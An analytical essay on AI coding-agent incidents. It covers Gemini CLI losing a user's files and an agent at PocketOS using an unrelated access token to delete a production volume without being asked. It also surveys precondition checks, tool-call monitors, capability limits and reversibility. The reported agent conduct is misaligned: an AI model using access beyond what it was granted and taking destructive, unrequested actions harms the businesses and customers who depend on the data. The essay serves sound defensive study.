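### A folder that may never have existed

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google that takes typed instructions. On 21 July 2025, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, he asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new one. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the following sequence, based on Gupta's own analysis:

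1. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.
3. It ran a command to move the files to the new folder.
4. Gupta couldn't find the files and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent couldn't find them either and told him that it had lost his data.

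One precondition of the move was that the new folder existed. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when told to move it to a folder that doesn't exist. Every file therefore received the same name, and each overwrote the one before until only the last remained. The report describes the loss as permanent, but it was probably small because Gupta had set up a separate folder for his experiments.

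Whether the all-states rule would have stopped the move depends on what the agent considered possible after trying to create the folder.

| How the agent treats the command to create the folder | Possible states afterwards | Does the rule allow the move? |
|---|---|---|
| It always works | Folder exists | Yes |
| It may fail, and the agent has not checked | Folder exists, or folder is missing | No |
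| It may fail, but the agent mistakes the failure for a success | Folder exists | Yes |
| It may fail, and the agent recognises the failure | Folder is missing | No |

The incident, as Gupta describes it, fits either row with a "yes". The agent acted on a belief state that contained only one state, and it was the wrong one. The precondition held in every state the agent considered, so the rule would have permitted the move.

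If the agent assumed that creating a folder always succeeds, its model of that action left out the possibility of failure. Including it would give the belief state two possible states, one with the folder and one without, and the rule would then forbid the move until the agent had checked for the folder. If the agent misread the result of the command, a better model of the action would not have helped. In both cases, a separate program that checked the disk would have detected that the folder was missing.

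The agent could also have used a command that fails harmlessly. A commenter on frontpage shows that adding a backslash after the folder's name makes Windows report an error and move nothing if the folder is missing. The no-effect reading is then accurate, so the agent could try the move without first checking that the folder exists.

But Gupta's explanation of the loss may be wrong. The incident record links to a transcript from PowerShell, a command-line program for Windows. Microsoft's documentation page *Move-Item* describes almost the same situation for PowerShell's move command. If the destination folder is missing, the command renames the first file to the folder's name, then reports an error because the name is taken and leaves the other files where they were.

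Commenters on Gupta's post had similar doubts about the older Windows command line. One noted that repeated overwriting would have left a file with the new folder's name, but the transcript shows no such file. Another suspected that the folder existed and the agent later searched for it in the wrong place, in which case the move's precondition was met.

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and that AI had helped with his analysis. His account is better evidence that he could no longer find his files than of how they disappeared.

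### A volume with production data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the storage volume with its customers' data. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

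1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across login credentials that didn't match.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

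The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data, which PocketOS's customers were using to run their businesses. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

At first, the newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived the next morning to collect cars, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

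Railway later recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has all its data back. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

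A cautious model of the deletion would have included several preconditions.

| Precondition | Did it hold? | How the agent could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had asked for the deletion | No | From its instructions |
| The token was meant for this purpose | No | By asking Crane |
| The volume held no production data | No | By looking up what used the volume, or by asking Crane |
| A usable copy existed elsewhere | Yes, though Crane did not know | By asking Railway |

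Nobody had asked for the deletion, and the agent could have seen that without reasoning about uncertainty. An ordinary precondition check for such a request would have blocked the command. The agent later quoted an instruction not to run destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of files, so the instruction doesn't literally cover storage volumes, but the agent's explanation treated it as if it did.

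Suppose the agent considered two states possible, one where the volume held only staging data and one where it was shared with production. The precondition about production data failed in the second state, so the all-states rule would have blocked the deletion, and the agent would have had to look up the volume or ask Crane. If the agent considered only the first state possible, the rule would have allowed the deletion.

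### Acknowledged uncertainty and false certainty

The rule protects against *acknowledged uncertainty*, where the belief state includes a state in which the action would fail, but not against *false certainty*, where the belief state leaves out the true state. The Gemini CLI incident, as reported, was a case of false certainty, while the PocketOS incident could have been either.

The agent used the word "guessed" after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation. The word suggests that the agent was unsure and took the chance, which would make its plan reckless in Cimatti and Roveri's sense. But commenters on Gupta's post disagreed about how far to trust explanations given after the fact. One argued that a model asked for its reasons only plays the part of a person answering the question. Another replied that a model can at least reread the record of the session and summarise what happened.

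Both points apply to PocketOS. A record of the session could confirm that the agent did not look up the volume before deleting it, but it could show that the agent ignored a doubt only if the doubt appeared in text written before the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends caution because part of the account comes from the chatbot.

Abdelwahab's description fits false certainty better. He writes that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging, or misunderstand the difference. If that happened here, the agent never considered it possible that the volume was shared, and would have deleted it even if it had followed the all-states rule.

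Crane considers Railway's failures "arguably worse" than Cursor's. He objects that Railway's system required no confirmation, stored backups on the same volume as the data, and gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab disputes part of this, saying that tokens with narrower permissions existed, though Railway did not make the choice clear, and that there were separate off-site backups. Computing reports that many users on X thought PocketOS could be just as much to blame. Crane and Railway both have an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on the deletion command, the token's excessive permissions and the lack of confirmation.

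A later case looks more clearly like false certainty. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarised a TechRadar story about an agent rebuilding a test environment. Some of the environment's folders were junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It had not checked the precondition that everything inside the test environment was part of that environment. The account is short and second-hand, but the mistake is clear from it.

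One response is to add more possible failures to the belief state. An agent could assume that any earlier command might have failed and that any folder might be a link. It would then have to check more often, and each check takes effort, as in Boutilier's driving example. Checking that a folder exists before moving every file into it is little trouble compared with losing the files. But the modeller can only add possibilities that someone has thought of, and an agent whose model has never included junctions has no reason to look for them.

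### Checking the world instead of the agent's beliefs

Several research systems from 2026 use a separate program to check an agent's *tool calls*, the commands it sends to a file system, database or other service. Like the coast guard robot's list of safe moves, these checks depend on information from outside the agent's beliefs.

*StateMirror* (2026) compares each call with the agent's actual workspace. For an action a in a state s, it defines

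H(a, s) = the preconditions of a that are false in s

If this set is not empty, the call counts as a "hallucinated tool call", and the system aims to detect it before it runs. For the move in Gupta's account, the set would contain "the destination folder exists". The agent's confidence does not affect the result, because s is the real state. Such a check can therefore catch an agent that is certain but wrong, provided someone has listed the precondition and the program can observe whether it holds.

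In *ToolGate* (2026), the program keeps its own record of the state and lets the model choose only among tools whose preconditions hold. After each call, the program updates the record only if the result satisfies a *postcondition*, which specifies what a correct result must look like. If creating a folder returned an error, the record would not include the folder, so the model could not choose to move files into it.

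This check examines the returned result, including its format and whether its values are in the right range. The Gemini agent later suggested that its command had "failed silently". If so, there may have been no error message, and only checking the disk would have revealed the problem.

Other systems set conditions on the order of calls. *Soteria* (2026) uses logical formulas to describe which sequences are safe. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) turns similar requirements into automata that can block a proposed call. The checks are deterministic and use no language model, so a persuasive but mistaken argument from the agent cannot change the result.

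A similar rule could require an agent to look up a volume before deleting it. The PocketOS agent would then have received the information it lacked, but might still have ignored or misread it. To prevent that, the rule would also have to specify what the lookup must show, such as that no production service uses the volume.

Writing such conditions for every tool is a lot of work. *Contract2Tool* (2026) generates them from the available evidence about a tool. For instance, a tool that updates a calendar may require an event identifier and be labeled high-risk because it changes something outside the agent. The system then translates these conditions into a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no term for a shared volume, the finished description cannot include the condition that mattered at PocketOS.

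Generated conditions also lack the guarantee that the truck's conservative model provides. A generated description can leave out a real precondition from the start, and a call can then pass the check and still fail.

### Instructions, checks and missing powers

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by how strongly software enforces them. The paper studies programs that call language models, but its three levels also fit the safeguards at PocketOS:

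- A *prompt-only* constraint appears in the model's instructions, and no program verifies it. The instruction about destructive commands was of this kind.
- A *code-checked* constraint is one that a program tests. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.
- A *capability-bound* constraint is impossible to violate because the model lacks the necessary power. A token that could only manage domains would have imposed one.

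With such a token, Railway would have rejected the deletion whatever the agent believed. Restricting the token protects against false certainty without anyone having to predict which facts the agent might get wrong.

Where a check runs also affects which requests it catches. The PocketOS agent sent a general-purpose web request straight to Railway, which Abdelwahab writes bypassed protections in other parts of the product. A program that checked only calls to Railway's official agent tools would have missed the request. To catch it, the program would have had to inspect every web request and recognise that this one deleted a volume. A check run by Railway itself would apply however the request arrived.

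Some software makers already treat agents differently from people. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes database software that blocks an agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. This works only if the software detects that an agent sent the command. Prisma considers this safeguard insufficient and argues for a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

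### The price of stopping

If a check blocks an action, the agent has to find another way, ask someone or leave the task unfinished. If the agent at PocketOS had stopped, a staging task would have waited until Crane sorted out the credentials. That delay would have been minor compared with the loss of data, but an agent that stopped at every doubtful command would be of little use.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) measures how often a guard has to interrupt an agent's work. It sorts tool calls into five classes by whether a mistake can be undone. The class can depend on the call's details as well as the tool, and the default is cautious when information is missing. The guard then requires approval at certain points in a session.

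In tests on recorded sessions, the guard stopped for approval all 29 identifiable actions that attacks on the agent had caused. A simpler guard that distinguished only reading from writing stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, the first guard added nine approval points, or about one per 134 sessions.

These are good results, but they come from only 29 cases. Even with no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 10%. Also, the cases were attacks, and an agent's own mistakes may involve different actions.

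The classes are also uncertain. The draft ratings differed from the existing labels for 118 of 481 comparable tools, about a quarter. Of the 148 ratings an AI-assisted reviewer approved, only 75 matched the draft.

If an agent asks for approval too often, people may stop reading the requests. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article claims that many users set their agents to confirm everything automatically. Approval also helps only if the person knows more than the agent or is given the missing information. A request to delete a volume identified by a long code might not have alerted Crane. One of the warnings he suggests would tell the user that the volume contains production data, which is the fact the precondition depends on.

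### Making actions reversible

A designer can make mistakes easy to undo instead of trying to prevent them all. An action whose precondition fails then comes closer to having no effect, as under the no-effect reading, so there is less reason to forbid actions whose preconditions are uncertain.

At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes of the incident, so the delay would have left him plenty of time to undo the deletion, though it would not help with a mistake that nobody noticed for three days.

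*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action can restore the previous state of the world, and as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would take too many resources. An agent's beliefs are always reversible because a program can cut the later text from the model's input, but the outside world is only partly reversible.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on a condition the agent has not checked. Moving files into an existing, empty folder is reversible because the agent can move them back. If the folder is missing and each file overwrites the last, as Gupta believed happened, reversing the move cannot recover the overwritten files. An agent that is falsely certain the folder exists will therefore also be falsely certain that it can undo the move.

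A copy made beforehand avoids this problem because it can be restored regardless of why the action went wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that can restore the earlier state after a failed action. The system slowed work by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The paper compares this delay with an "essentially infinite" cost of recovery after a disaster, but that is an exaggeration, since PocketOS's outage lasted about 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds. Counting only time, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents such an outage at least once in every 60,000 operations.

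The backup copy must also survive the agent's mistake. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so the deletion also removed the usual way to undo it. Abdelwahab explains that the off-site copies remained but the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. In the September incident, the agent also damaged the project's Git repository, so the owner could not recover the file history from it.

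Even an intact copy may not be enough for recovery. In experiments with files, Git, a database and three web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on the saved state, later changes and the recovery method. If someone has edited a file since the mistake, restoring the old version may destroy the new work.

Effects on outside services are even harder to undo. If an agent rents a server by mistake, restoring the files on its own computer does not stop the charges. The sandboxing system would have to send the service a command to shut the server down, and the paper concludes that such a system must know how to reverse every call it permits. Some calls cannot be fully reversed. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient will still have read the first one. Similarly, Railway restored PocketOS's data, but the rental companies had already spent Saturday reconstructing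 bookings by hand.

Research has paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to undo a decision or its effects. Even fewer offered a way to reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.
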